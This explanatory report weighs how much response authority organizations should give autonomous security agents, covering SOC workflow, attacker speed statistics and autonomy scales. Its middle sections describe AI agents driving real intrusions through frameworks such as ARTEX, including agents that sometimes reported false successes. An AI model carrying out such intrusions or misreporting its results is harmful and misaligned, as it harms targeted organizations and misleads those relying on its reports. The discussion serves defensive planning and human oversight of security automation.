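# How much response authority to delegate to autonomous security agents

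## What response authority is

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's computer systems for signs of intrusion, investigates what it finds and starts the response. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the American not-for-profit research company MITRE, describes work that runs from monitoring and detection through analysis to response and recovery. Some SOCs are large teams under a single head. In a small firm, whoever runs the computers may do this work as a side duty, and many organizations pay an outside provider to do it.

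Response authority is the permission to take a given response action on given systems. A response action is any change to systems or accounts that stops or limits a suspected attack, such as disconnecting a laptop or locking an account. Unlike monitoring and investigation, these actions interfere with things that other departments own and need for their work. SANS, a security training organization, notes that a SOC protects assets it does not own and struggles without a clear charter and authority to act. The charter is a written document that sets out the SOC's function, scope and powers, including its response authority. MITRE recommends that executives sign it.

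For a long time, analysts usually held response authority. Companies now also give it to software, including systems that run on language models, and must decide how much to give, for which actions and under what supervision.

### One alert, from detection to recovery

An invented manufacturer with 4,000 workstations, 300 servers and one factory illustrates the sequence. Its SOC is small, and one on-call lead covers it at night. In an ordinary month, analysts and tools propose about 40 isolations, each of which would cut a machine off from the network because an intruder may control it. All of these figures are illustrative.

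At 2:10 one morning, a workstation in the accounts department runs a program that reads stored passwords from memory. The workstation then tries to log in to a file server its user has never opened. The current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), calls any observable occurrence of this kind an event. Nearly all events are harmless, and there are far too many for people to read, so monitoring software filters them and raises alerts about a few.

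In triage, the next step, an analyst checks whether the alert looks real, how serious it is and how soon someone must act. Nelson and colleagues suggest ranking incidents by factors such as the importance of the machine, the data at stake, how far the attack has progressed and how easily the organization could recover. They advise against handling incidents in order of arrival.

Triage takes up much of a SOC's attention. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. The paper puts the share of false alarms at up to 99% in one passage and as much as 80% in another, citing different studies, so neither figure is very reliable as an average. If 80% of a company's alerts were false, software that acted on every alert without triage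 would be wrong four times out of five.

In the invented company, the alert survives triage and the on-call lead starts to investigate. The program could be a password-stealing tool or a test that a colleague in IT scheduled overnight and forgot to announce. She pulls the login records, looks up the program, and checks whether other machines have run it. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the company Dariel, told the trade site IT-Online that an analyst can spend most of an hour gathering information before making a judgement. That is one practitioner's estimate, though it fits the number of separate tools an analyst has to consult. When the evidence meets criteria the organization set beforehand, the lead declares an incident.

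The next step is containment, which means response actions that stop the attacker from spreading. The lead isolates the workstation and disables the account that tried to reach the file server. Some teams deliberately delay containment so that they can watch the intruder and collect evidence. Nelson and colleagues warn that this can be dangerous, because the attacker may gain wider access or compromise other systems, and they tell teams to consult the legal department first. An accidental delay, for instance because the lead was asleep, is just as dangerous.

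After containment, the team removes what the attacker left behind, such as malicious files and hijacked accounts, and closes the weakness that let the attacker in. Then, during recovery, staff rebuild machines or restore them from clean backups, change passwords, reconnect everything and confirm that it works. According to Nelson and colleagues, recovery now often takes weeks or months, whereas about a decade ago response and recovery together usually took a day or two. Isolating a machine takes moments, and doing it early can spare a company much of the later work.

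### What a SOC can do to a system

Vendors use different names for response actions, but the common ones come down to a short list.

- Isolate a machine: cut it off from the network, so that an intruder can neither control it nor use it to reach other machines.
- Disable an account: stop a person, or a program with its own login, from signing in.
- End sessions: sign a user out everywhere, so that an intruder who is already logged in loses access.
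- Block an address: refuse traffic to or from a particular internet address or domain.
- Stop a program: end it while it is running, on one machine or on every machine that has it open.
- Quarantine a file: move it to a locked store where nobody can run it.
- Delete mail: remove a message, usually a fraudulent one, from the mailboxes it reached.
- Remove a firewall rule: withdraw a standing instruction about which traffic may pass between networks.
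- Shut down a site: disconnect or switch off an entire office or factory.

Response actions of the same kind can differ in how much they affect. Security Experts Community's *RS0003*, a public catalogue of containment measures, has separate entries for quarantining a file by its hash and by its format. Quarantining by hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents, affects only exact copies of that file, while quarantining by format could affect every document of the same type.

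Isolation shows the same spread, since it can interrupt one employee or take down a whole group of business systems. It also does not cut a machine off completely. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, the manual for Defender for Endpoint, an isolated machine stays connected to the Defender service, so staff can keep monitoring it and release it at any time. On some versions of Windows, they can also leave email and chat working. Microsoft warns in the same manual that isolating a server running Hyper-V, its software for hosting many virtual machines on one physical machine, cuts off every virtual machine on that server.

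### The software that acts

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on workstations and servers that records what programs do, flags malicious behavior and can isolate the machine or stop a program. In a memorandum to federal agencies, the White House (2021) described it as continuous monitoring of endpoints (the computers and phones on a network) combined with "rules-based automated response and analysis capabilities". MITRE considers endpoint data generally more informative than network traffic for detecting and confirming intrusions, which helps explain why EDR is so often both the source of the alert and the tool used to act on it. In the invented company, EDR detected the password theft, and the lead used it to isolate the workstation.

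Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms connect EDR, firewalls, login systems and other tools, and run playbooks across them. A playbook is a fixed sequence of steps written in advance for one kind of alert. The manufacturer might have one that isolates a workstation, opens a ticket and texts the on-call lead when EDR reports password theft on that workstation with high confidence. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes playbooks as combining plans for incident response with plans for keeping the business running. The agency expects playbooks to take over some steps from human responders, but never to replace the responders. It also considers SOAR usually unsuitable for organizations that lack an experienced security team or an established system for collecting and analyzing logs, since a playbook can only be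 as good as the detection that triggers it.

A security agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to investigate alerts and choose response actions. It receives an alert as text, requests data such as the account's recent logins, and uses each result to decide what to look up next until it has enough to write a conclusion. It may then recommend an action or carry one out. According to Slankamenac, most of the benefit so far comes between the alert and the decision, when the agent gathers evidence, groups related alerts, and closes obvious false alarms with the reason on record. Unlike a playbook, the agent doesn't need a step written in advance for the exact case.

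### Authority and autonomy

Letting software respond involves two separate choices, about its authority and its autonomy. Authority is what the software may do and to which systems. Autonomy is how independently of a person it may use that authority. An agent that may isolate any of 4,300 machines, but only if the on-call lead approves each isolation, has wide authority and little autonomy. An agent that may quarantine files on ten test machines without approval has narrow authority and a lot of autonomy.

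Security products already build in the first of these choices. To isolate a device in Defender, a user needs a role that includes response actions and access to the device's group, so the permission covers both the action and its target. Organizations can also set the boundary by exclusion. Microsoft's *Understanding managed response* describes a service in which the company's experts may take a list of actions on any device or user the customer has not excluded, including a machine the customer forgot to exclude.

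Secureworks' *Proactive Response Actions Overview* illustrates the second choice, how much independence to grant. By default, the security provider's analysts must get the customer's explicit permission before they isolate a machine, block an address, disable a user or end a user's sessions. A customer can instead authorize specified actions beforehand, and Secureworks then takes them without contacting the customer first. The actions are the same under both arrangements, and only the analysts' independence differs. The distinction predates autonomous agents, since it already applies to human analysts.

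Two arrangements are common with software. Human in the loop means a person approves each action before it takes effect. If the manufacturer works this way, all of its 40 monthly isolations wait for approval. Human on the loop means the system acts while a person watches and can stop or undo the action. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption is of this second kind. It contains a device and the user accounts on it as soon as the software detects a human-operated attack, while staff follow the status in a web portal. *Microsoft Defender can now automatically isolate compromised devices during active attacks*, an article on the trade site VPNCentral and so weaker evidence than the manual, described a preview version, current in May 2026, that isolates compromised workstations and lets staff review and release them. Mohsin and colleagues use a finer scale of five levels, from manual to fully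 autonomous.

Firewalls and antivirus programs have had some response authority for decades, dropping traffic and quarantining files without asking anyone. Few people would want to approve each blocked connection. Nelson and colleagues treat such automation as ordinary practice. They suggest that organizations consider letting antivirus software, operating systems and network devices perform some containment automatically, so long as human responders can still choose actions by hand.

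Autonomous agents exercise more judgment than older security software and can affect more systems. A firewall applies a rule that a person wrote, to one connection at a time. Antivirus software typically compares a file with known malicious ones, and a mistake usually affects one file on one machine, although a faulty update can repeat it everywhere. An agent weighs ambiguous evidence in a situation nobody described beforehand, and it may hold permissions over accounts, servers and network rules together. Slankamenac similarly argues that generative AI adds the ability to read context, combine evidence from different sources and choose between possible actions, so before anyone switches the system on, somebody must decide what it may do without asking. Scope can also grow without more judgment, as when a simple playbook gets permission to isolate servers as well as workstations.

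### Acting wrongly and acting too late

False containment is a response failure in which the system acts against something harmless. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may mistake regular behavior for an attack, isolate the affected system and disrupt services. Suppose the program on the accounts workstation was really a forgotten IT test. The accountant arrives at eight and cannot work until somebody releases the machine. The same mistake on the server that schedules production might stop the factory.

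Slankamenac suggests that a company's leadership might accept that one or two percent of automatic actions will be errors that someone has to reverse by hand. At 40 isolations a month, that is about five to ten wrong isolations a year. His figure is illustrative rather than measured. It is also of little use unless the company specifies which machines it covers, because the same error rate could mean ten accountants who can't work or ten stopped production lines.

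A response can also fail by coming too late. Suppose instead that the program belonged to an intruder, and that the lead took forty minutes to wake up, log in and review the proposal. By then the intruder may have used the stolen passwords on the file server and no longer need the workstation being isolated. If the manufacturer's proposals arrive evenly around the clock, about 13 of the 40 come during the eight hours of night, roughly one every second night, and each waits for the same person.

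Reducing one error tends to increase the other. If the company demands more evidence before anyone or anything acts, it isolates fewer healthy machines but gives real intruders more time. Requiring a person's approval takes time in every case and helps only when that person notices something the software missed. Better detection, however, can reduce both errors, and poor detection can make both worse. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes how analysts who face a flood of false alarms become fatigued and miss real incidents or respond to them late.

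## Does the speed of attacks require autonomous response?

The main argument for letting software act without approval is that people are too slow. An intruder now takes minutes, and sometimes seconds, to get from the first compromised machine to the next. A person cannot notice an alert, judge it and approve a response in that time.

The conclusion could be wrong even if both factual claims are true. The manufacturer's on-call lead might be late because the alert sat unread for 15 minutes, in which case the company needs to read alerts faster and she can keep her power to approve responses. Or the company might have protected its stored passwords so well that the intruder's speed hardly mattered. The argument also covers only the harm of acting late, not the harm of acting wrongly.

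### Who makes the argument

Kevin Mandia, who founded the incident-response firm Mandiant, makes the plainest argument that fast attacks require autonomous response. He told CNBC that autonomous AI attackers would soon complete attacks in minutes that used to take days. His new company, Armadin, builds autonomous security agents and has raised $189.9 million, according to ABC Money's *AI Security Startup Shatters Records With $190M Raise* (2026).

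In August, Armadin (2026) announced a three-day test in which its agents attacked a large institution while another company, TENEX.ai, defended it. TENEX.ai's software triaged 101,169 alerts, about 23 a minute, faster than any human team could have read them. But the company's analysts still decided what to escalate, so the test is better evidence for automated triage than for automated containment. Both companies also sell the capabilities it demonstrated.

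Other vendors make similar arguments. At a conference in March, Francis deSouza, who runs security products at Google Cloud, called a human in the loop "just too slow" for many defensive processes during an attack by AI agents. Buyers in IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) were more cautious. PayPal's security chief said his company had removed people only from some high-confidence cases. His counterpart at Nationwide Building Society would not let an agent lead his defense today but wants that to be possible later.

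Even some vendors don't call for full autonomy. Gonen Fink of Palo Alto Networks told CRN in *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks* (2026) that response to known threats could become completely automatic, leaving people to look at new ones. A fixed playbook could handle much of that automatic response.

An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, makes a more careful version of the argument. It divides a response into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. It argues that AI can shrink the first two steps to almost nothing, but that as long as a person decides, the whole cycle runs at that person's pace. An adversary who takes the person out of the cycle works orders of magnitude faster.

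The author also doubts that human review always adds much. A reviewer who redoes the software's analysis loses the speed advantage, and one who does not can only check whether the result looks plausible. Review by someone who doesn't understand the changes adds delay but no safety. The author's example is a Microsoft program in which US-based "digital escorts" entered changes to government systems on behalf of more skilled engineers in China, often without understanding the changes.

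Still, the author rejects a blanket case for autonomy and asks for rules that distinguish reversible from irreversible actions and contained from uncontained effects. The essay's main figures come from the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack. That average fell below a year around 2021 and below a day in 2026. It indicates how quickly companies need to patch software, and a company could patch far too late whether or not its on-call lead has to approve isolations.

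### What the published times measure

Breakout time is the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised system to another. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells EDR and investigates intrusions, put the average at 29 minutes for criminal groups in 2025. It called this 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In another intrusion, the intruder began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

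These times come from intrusions that CrowdStrike saw, and presumably only from those in which the intruder moved beyond the first machine, since the others have no breakout time. The average covers crime but not state espionage, and it doesn't show how much the times vary. If a few slow intrusions pull the average up, more than half of intruders are faster than 29 minutes, and a team that always responded in 28 minutes would still be too slow to stop most of them.

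Criminal groups increasingly specialize: one breaks in, then passes the access to another that steals data or deploys ransomware. According to *M-Trends 2026*, from Google's Mandiant (Kutscher, 2026), the median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

The drop is so large because the hand-off has changed. The first group used to sell its access, often on underground forums, and the buyer then had to log in. Now the first group often installs the second group's malware during the original infection. So the 22 seconds usually measure how quickly a second tool arrives on the same machine, not how quickly anyone uses it.

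Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) describes a case in which a second group began hands-on activity about 70 minutes after the first infection, then destroyed backups and deployed ransomware. Hand-offs between groups appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022. They matter more for ransomware, where an earlier compromise was the most common way in, at 30% of cases.

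Kutscher advises defenders to treat routine malware alerts as urgent and deal with them before a human attacker starts issuing commands. A team can do this by shortening its alert queue. In the 70-minute case, a team would also have had time to approve a response if somebody had looked at the first alert.

Mandiant also reports a much longer interval, the median dwell time between an intrusion and its detection, which rose from 11 days to 14. Espionage and North Korean IT workers employed under false identities account for much of the rise, each with a median of 122 days. Companies that found the intrusion themselves took about nine days. Software with full authority to respond would not have acted during those days, because it too waits for an alert.

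### Automated intrusions in 2026

Until this year, most of the evidence on speed came from human attackers. One notable exception came in November 2025, when Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 targets and that the model had done 80 to 90% of the work (Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*).

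In July 2026, a developer known as Autumn-27 released ARTEX, a free framework for testing network security with AI agents. ARTEX connects to an outside language model and gives that model a command shell, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides an intrusion among several agents. Attackers were using it within weeks. The developer withdrew the code in October, but copies still circulate.

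In a November 13, 2026 alert, the FBI said that attackers had used ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing framework, since at least August against targets including banks, governments, hospitals and manufacturers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. ARTEX produces noisy traffic that may well trigger alerts, but its speed leaves defenders little time to coordinate a response.

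The FBI's three-hour figure and the 29-minute breakout time cover different parts of an attack. The FBI's figure runs from the choice of target to powerful access, while breakout time covers only the first move inside the network.

The alert links ARTEX to a compromise of ConnectWise Cloud Backup that reached more than 2,250 customer environments, but that figure counts attempted sign-ins, not confirmed breaches, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026). India's national computer emergency team also warned on November 4 about a group using ARTEX and other AI tools against financial and cryptocurrency firms.

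In the larger of two campaigns that illustrate the pace of attacks, a group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used a single ARTEX controller against more than 200 organizations in 11 days. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's estimate that a human intruder types up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders were active after breaking in at nine organizations. Its estimate of about 140 compromised targets includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence.

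The security company Kaspersky documented the smaller campaign, against schools and universities, which used a different framework. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the attackers broke in by hand, spent about a day looking around and went quiet for two weeks. Once they installed the agent, it secured its foothold and surveyed the machine within two minutes, then took about five hours to map the network. A few days later, it moved between machines, stole passwords and exported a database in less than an hour. The attackers controlled administrator accounts three to four days after installing the agent.

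The agents work in fast bursts with long gaps between them. Google's researchers saw one ARTEX sequence produce 27 events in 23 seconds, too fast for anyone to approve a response. But a defender who noticed the two-minute survey in Kaspersky's case would have had hours to isolate the machine. Rohit Nambiar of Google also said in iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* that there was no evidence yet of attackers hacking fully autonomously, without a human.

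It is hard to tell how common such attacks are. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in part of October. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports that a scan by the research company Censys found 1,465 machines with an ARTEX console open to the internet, about 815 of which looked like separate deployments. Some probably belong to legitimate testers, and the scan misses attackers who hide the console. None of these counts measures the share of all intrusions that involve AI agents. CrowdStrike's counts show fast growth from a small base, so a company planning for next year should expect such an attack but not assume that most attacks will be like it.

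### Hutchins's reply

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, responded to the vendors in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (September 2026). He argues that fast automated attacks are not new, that language models have not caused the recent acceleration, and that buying AI to speed up a SOC mostly addresses the wrong delay.

His history starts in 1988, when the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under a day. In 2003, SQL Slammer infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable system in under ten minutes. WannaCry spread between networks with nobody directing it. Language models are slow by comparison. He estimates that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of machines in the time a chatbot takes to answer a greeting.

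Hutchins says that what vendors call machine speed concerns one part of an attack, in which an intruder moves through a company's network and gains access to more powerful accounts. People still did most of that work by hand. Hutchins thinks a simple script could have automated it years ago, but criminals didn't bother because they were already succeeding. He also points out that breakout times in CrowdStrike's own graph have fallen steadily since 2021, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and that the company offers little evidence that AI explains the later decline.

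Mandiant's findings are consistent with this. Kutscher traces most breaches to human and systemic failures, and does not consider 2025 the year breaches became the direct result of AI.

According to Hutchins, the decisive delay comes after the alert. Typically, he says, the EDR detects the password theft and raises an alert, but the organization acts too slowly. The alert may wait behind hundreds of false ones. Then the SOC declares an incident, and other departments, which often control the affected systems, discuss what to do. This can take days. Meanwhile, the stolen passwords still work, so the intruder may already be on another machine when the SOC cleans the first. If remediation takes 30 minutes and breakout takes 29, he argues, even a SOC that triaged alerts in a millisecond would be too late to stop the intruder from spreading.

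He would rather prevent password theft. Windows can keep stored passwords in a protected area that an intruder on the machine cannot read, and a company can give every machine a different administrator password. Firewall rules can block unnecessary connections between workstations. These defenses work however fast the attack moves, because they limit what the intruder can steal and which machines the intruder can reach.

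ARTEX has weakened the part of the argument that rests on cost. In September, Hutchins called AI-automated attacks extremely rare and expensive. He cited a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview model took over an undefended practice network in three of ten attempts, and he estimated that each success cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000. By November, researchers at Check Point had found ARTEX agents running large attacks with little human input for a few hundred dollars, although the agents still failed often and sometimes reported false successes. Most attackers used cheap Chinese models. His estimate was reasonable for one expensive model on one test, but it was a poor guide to what attackers would do two months later.

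His advice on prevention is better supported. Many ARTEX-linked attacks relied on weak or known passwords and accounts without a second login step, according to UA.News' *More than 800 exposed systems with Artex tool found online*. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, a company Hutchins criticizes, said in Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* that AI mainly increases the speed and scale of existing methods, and that organizations can still detect and stop such attacks if they watch their systems around the clock.

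Despite the essay's title, Hutchins also supports some autonomous response. When an alert has a low rate of false alarms, he wants software to isolate the machine and lock its user's account without waiting for an analyst. EDR products can already do this. His main example is password theft. He says almost nobody triggers that alert by accident, and a company can reconnect a machine but cannot "un-ransom a network." He and Mandia agree that some containment should happen without approval, but they disagree about whether it requires a language model.

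However, Hutchins doesn't give a measured error rate for these alerts, and the manufacturer's IT department could have set one off with its forgotten test. His remark about reconnecting a machine also applies better to an accountant's laptop than to a server that schedules production, because the factory may lose a shift of production before anyone reconnects the server.

### A time budget

The manufacturer can compare its own delays with these figures. Suppose that on a weekday, an alert about password theft takes the following path, with every number invented:

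- Detection takes 2 minutes.
- The alert waits in the queue for 12 minutes.
- An analyst spends 10 minutes on triage.
- The lead takes 8 minutes to approve the isolation.
- The EDR carries it out in 1 minute.

The total is 33 minutes, four more than the average breakout time. If software reads each alert as it arrives, queue and triage together take 1 minute and the total falls to 12 minutes, with the lead still approving every isolation. If the company also removes her approval, the total falls to 4 minutes.

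Automating the reading saves 21 minutes, and removing the approval saves another 8. The larger saving requires no response authority, since the software only investigates and recommends.

The table compares the three totals with attacks from the published reports. In one attack, a criminal group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes (CrowdStrike, 2026).

| What the attacker did | Time | People do every step (33 min) | Automated triage, person approves (12 min) | Automated triage, no approval (4 min) | Source |
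|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest breakout | 27 seconds | Too late | Too late | Too late | CrowdStrike |
| From break-in to start of data theft | Within 4 minutes | Too late | Too late | Too late, or level at best | CrowdStrike |
| From account takeover to data theft | Under 5 minutes | Too late | Too late | Possibly in time | CrowdStrike |
| Average breakout | 29 minutes | Too late | In time | In time | CrowdStrike |
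| From infection to second group's first activity | About 70 minutes | In time | In time | In time | Help Net Security |

Automated triage is enough against the average intruder, and there is time for a human to approve the response. Removing the approval step changes the outcome only for attacks that take between 4 and 12 minutes. The published figures don't include the number of intrusions in that range.

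At night, however, if the on-call lead needs 40 minutes to respond, automated triage only reduces the total to 44 minutes, which is slower than the average intruder. The company can either pay someone to stay awake or let software isolate workstations while the lead sleeps. For a small SOC, slow response at night is a much better reason for autonomy than the 27-second record.

The totals also depend on some generous assumptions. They count from the start of the intrusion, although many intrusions go unnoticed for days. One minute for queue and triage may be optimistic. Hutchins estimates that leading language models would need between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to process a text as long as his essay. At the slow end, the fully automated total rises from 4 minutes to about seven and a half. In *Under 3 Minutes*, the security company Mitiga aims to complete automated response, including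 triage, in less than three minutes, which is still several times longer than the fastest breakout.

Stolen passwords keep working from other machines, so the response also has to disable the accountant's account within the same few minutes. If that requires a request to another department, the full response takes much longer than 4 minutes.

When detection alone takes two minutes, alerts, agents and approvals all come too late to stop a 27-second attack. Only a block set up beforehand can stop it. The EDR can stop any program the moment it tries to read stored passwords, and a firewall can refuse connections between workstations at all times. The people in charge decide on these rules in advance, much as missile-defense crews must make some decisions before anything is in the air. Many companies already run such rules without someone approving each block, and a language model would only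 slow them down.

### Which actions speed justifies

Speed is a reason to skip approval when the harm grows within minutes of the alert, the action stops it from growing, and waiting for a person's answer would use up much of the available time. For the manufacturer, preset blocking meets these conditions most clearly, and it would be useless if it had to wait for approval. It consists of stopping a program that reads stored passwords, quarantining exact copies of known malicious files, and refusing connections that no workstation needs.

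Isolating a single workstation also qualifies for autonomous response when the alert rarely misfires, as does disabling an ordinary user's account or ending its sessions. The case for acting without approval is strong at night and weaker on a weekday afternoon, when the lead can answer in eight minutes. A company could reasonably let software act alone from 6 p.m. to 8 a.m. and require approval during the day.

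An intruder on the file server or the production scheduler may be just as fast, so speed is an equally good reason to isolate those machines quickly. But isolating one by mistake could stop the factory, and skipping approval would save the same eight minutes. Whether to skip it depends on how much harm a mistaken isolation would do, which breakout times don't measure. The same applies to blocking an address that the whole company uses or shutting down a site.

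The few minutes a person needs to check and approve the plan hardly matter in the later work of removal and recovery. They also matter little when an intruder has been inside for 122 days under a false identity, since software that acted alone would save only eight minutes.

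## Scales of autonomy for security operations

To respond faster, the manufacturer might let software isolate ordinary workstations at night without approval, but still require a person to approve the isolation of any server. Vendors and researchers describe such arrangements with numbered levels of autonomy, from software that does nothing to software that acts alone. Several of these scales exist for security work, and a company comparing products will probably encounter more than one.

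### Where the levels come from

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They separated four functions that can each be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the manufacturer's 12-minute response, for instance, software reads and interprets the alert, but the lead still chooses whether to isolate the machine. Parasuraman and colleagues also noted that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. For example, a lead who only approves proposals no longer gathers the evidence herself.

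Most autonomy scales for security operations are modeled on the one for cars. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard the engineering society SAE first issued in 2014, has six levels, from no automation (0) to full automation (5). Each level defines the roles the driver and the system are supposed to have, even if they act differently, so a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the driver's role.

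The SAE standard assigns a level to the feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels. It leaves out automatic emergency braking, which intervenes for a moment and does not take over the driving. Isolating one workstation is arguably more like emergency braking than like driving, so the analogy between driving and security response is loose. An early SAE summary, *automated driving*, calls the levels "descriptive rather than normative", which means that a higher level is not necessarily better.

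### Mohsin and colleagues' five levels

Mohsin and colleagues adapt the driving levels to the SOC:

- Level 0: analysts read the logs and carry out every response by hand.
- Level 1: software ranks alerts and recommends actions, and analysts decide.
- Level 2: software prepares a response and waits for approval of critical actions.
- Level 3: software carries out defined tasks, such as removing fraudulent mail or isolating machines, while analysts supervise and handle exceptions.
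- Level 4: software runs the whole response, including recovery, and analysts audit it and set policy.

The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 is less clear than the list suggests. In the example of Level 2, a playbook starts isolating machines when it detects malware but waits for confirmation before it isolates a critical server or a privileged account. Isolating an ordinary workstation apparently needs no approval even at Level 2.

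They also match the levels to the tiers by which many SOCs rank their staff. Tier 1 analysts watch alerts with software at Levels 0 to 2, Tier 2 analysts investigate and contain intrusions with software at Levels 2 and 3, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for hidden intruders with software at Levels 3 and 4. Tier 4 staff handle governance and check reports that software produces. This mapping conflicts with their own ratings of individual tasks. They assign very low autonomy to investigating a previously unknown exploit, which is senior work, and very high autonomy to blocking a known malicious address, which is routine.

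A formula links the parts of the framework:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

A is autonomy, C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is trust in the software, each between 0 and 1. The two λ values are weights. Trust is a weighted sum of the software's explainability, past performance and certainty. Human involvement, H, is 1 − A. Values of A around 0.4 to 0.6 correspond to Level 2, 0.7 to 0.8 to Level 3, and 0.9 to 1.0 to Level 4.

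Mohsin and colleagues don't estimate any of the weights, but invented numbers show how the formula behaves. Suppose each λ is 0.5 and the manufacturer's trust in its software is 0.8. The software's autonomy to isolate the accounts workstation, with complexity and risk both at 0.2, is 0.96. For the production scheduler, which can stop the factory, complexity is the same and risk is at its maximum of 1, but autonomy only falls to 0.88. Complete trust gives complete autonomy, however great the risk. With zero trust, autonomy to isolate the workstation is still 0.8, which is Level 3.

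The formula is useful as a list of factors to consider, but a company shouldn't use it to calculate permissions. The trust thresholds are also imprecise. Blocking a known malicious address requires "high" trust, sorting suspicious mail with human review requires "medium" trust, and investigating the unknown exploit requires "low" trust because people do most of the work.

Oversight doesn't have to shrink as autonomy grows, although the equation for human involvement also assumes that it does. For example, the manufacturer could let software isolate a workstation without asking and have it page the lead every time.

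Mohsin and colleagues tested the framework in a simulated seaport with 55 virtual machines, where teams of four attackers and ten defenders played out attacks on depth sensors, an ore conveyor and a driverless train. The defenders had CyberAlly, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT models. The share of false alarms reportedly fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes.

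Those are large improvements, but the paper describes no comparison group, so some of the gain may come from defenders getting better with practice. Analysts reversed some unintended blocks, but the paper does not report how many, or how often CyberAlly contained something harmless. The exercise also did not compare levels of autonomy. CyberAlly nominally worked at Level 2, with people approving major actions, yet in the train scenario it isolated plant controllers while people only supervised.

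### Zeltser's decision record

Lenny Zeltser's *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (2026) also has five levels. At L0 a person does all the work, and at L1 the AI recommends or drafts. At L2 it acts after a person approves each action. At L3 it acts within set limits and a person handles the exceptions, and at L4 it acts alone and a person audits the results. Zeltser regards the step from L2 to L3 as the largest increase in authority.

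He assigns a level to each kind of action within a workflow, such as reading data or deleting records, and records the decision in a table with one row per workflow. He wants teams to have one place to look up what they have allowed, and cites a 2026 SANS survey in which 41% of organizations used generative AI for security under strict policy while 39% used it informally with no policy. His sample row for isolating machines, whose values he invented, would suit the manufacturer:

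- Workflow: isolating machines after a detection.
- Autonomy by action: the agent reads data on its own (L4) but isolates a machine only after approval (L2).
- Accountable person: the SOC manager, with an on-call lead after hours.
- Gate: an analyst approves each isolation, and the lead approves any server or more than five workstations.
- Residual risk and safeguard: the agent could isolate a machine the business depends on, so every isolation pages the lead, and the help desk can release the machine in minutes.
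- Trigger and expiry: two false isolations in a quarter keep the agent at L2, a clean quarter is grounds for L3 within limits, and the row expires on a set date.

An autonomy level alone does not identify the accountable person or the gate. When both are specified and the software isolates the scheduler at 2 a.m., the manufacturer knows who can release it and who has to explain why the software was able to isolate it.

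### Scales from companies that sell security software

*The Autonomous SOC Manifesto* (Shuja, 2026) proposes six levels, L0 to L5, and gives an "autonomous action rate" for each. Despite its name, the rate measures the share of incidents, not actions, that software resolves from detection to documentation without a person approving or changing anything. It is zero at L0 and L1, up to 10% at L2, 20 to 50% at L3, 70 to 90% at L4 and at least 99% at L5.

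The share of incidents that software resolves on its own is a poor guide to response authority. Suppose the manufacturer has 2,000 incidents a month, of which 80% are false alarms, and closing a false alarm counts as resolving an incident. Software that correctly closes every false alarm but takes no action on any machine scores 80%, well within the range for L4. Software that isolates 40 machines without approval and leaves everything else to analysts scores 2%, in the range for L2, even though isolating those machines could stop the factory.

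Shuja is chief executive of SIRP, which sells a platform for autonomous security operations. He places assistants from CrowdStrike and Microsoft at L1 and describes his own product as designed toward L3. He says these placements rest on public descriptions, his thresholds are proposals, and no system's L4 operation had been independently verified as of April 2026. He also argues that L5 should not be a goal, because judging how much collateral harm is acceptable requires moral reasoning.

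Bobby Filar, head of AI at the security company Sublime, argues in *Trust, Then Autonomy* (2026) that a vendor cannot sell autonomy as a feature, because the customer grants it as evidence accumulates. His five levels run from 1, where AI only surfaces information, to 5, full autonomy. He also ranks the vendor's evidence, from impressive demos through repeatable benchmarks to months of results compared with human analysts.

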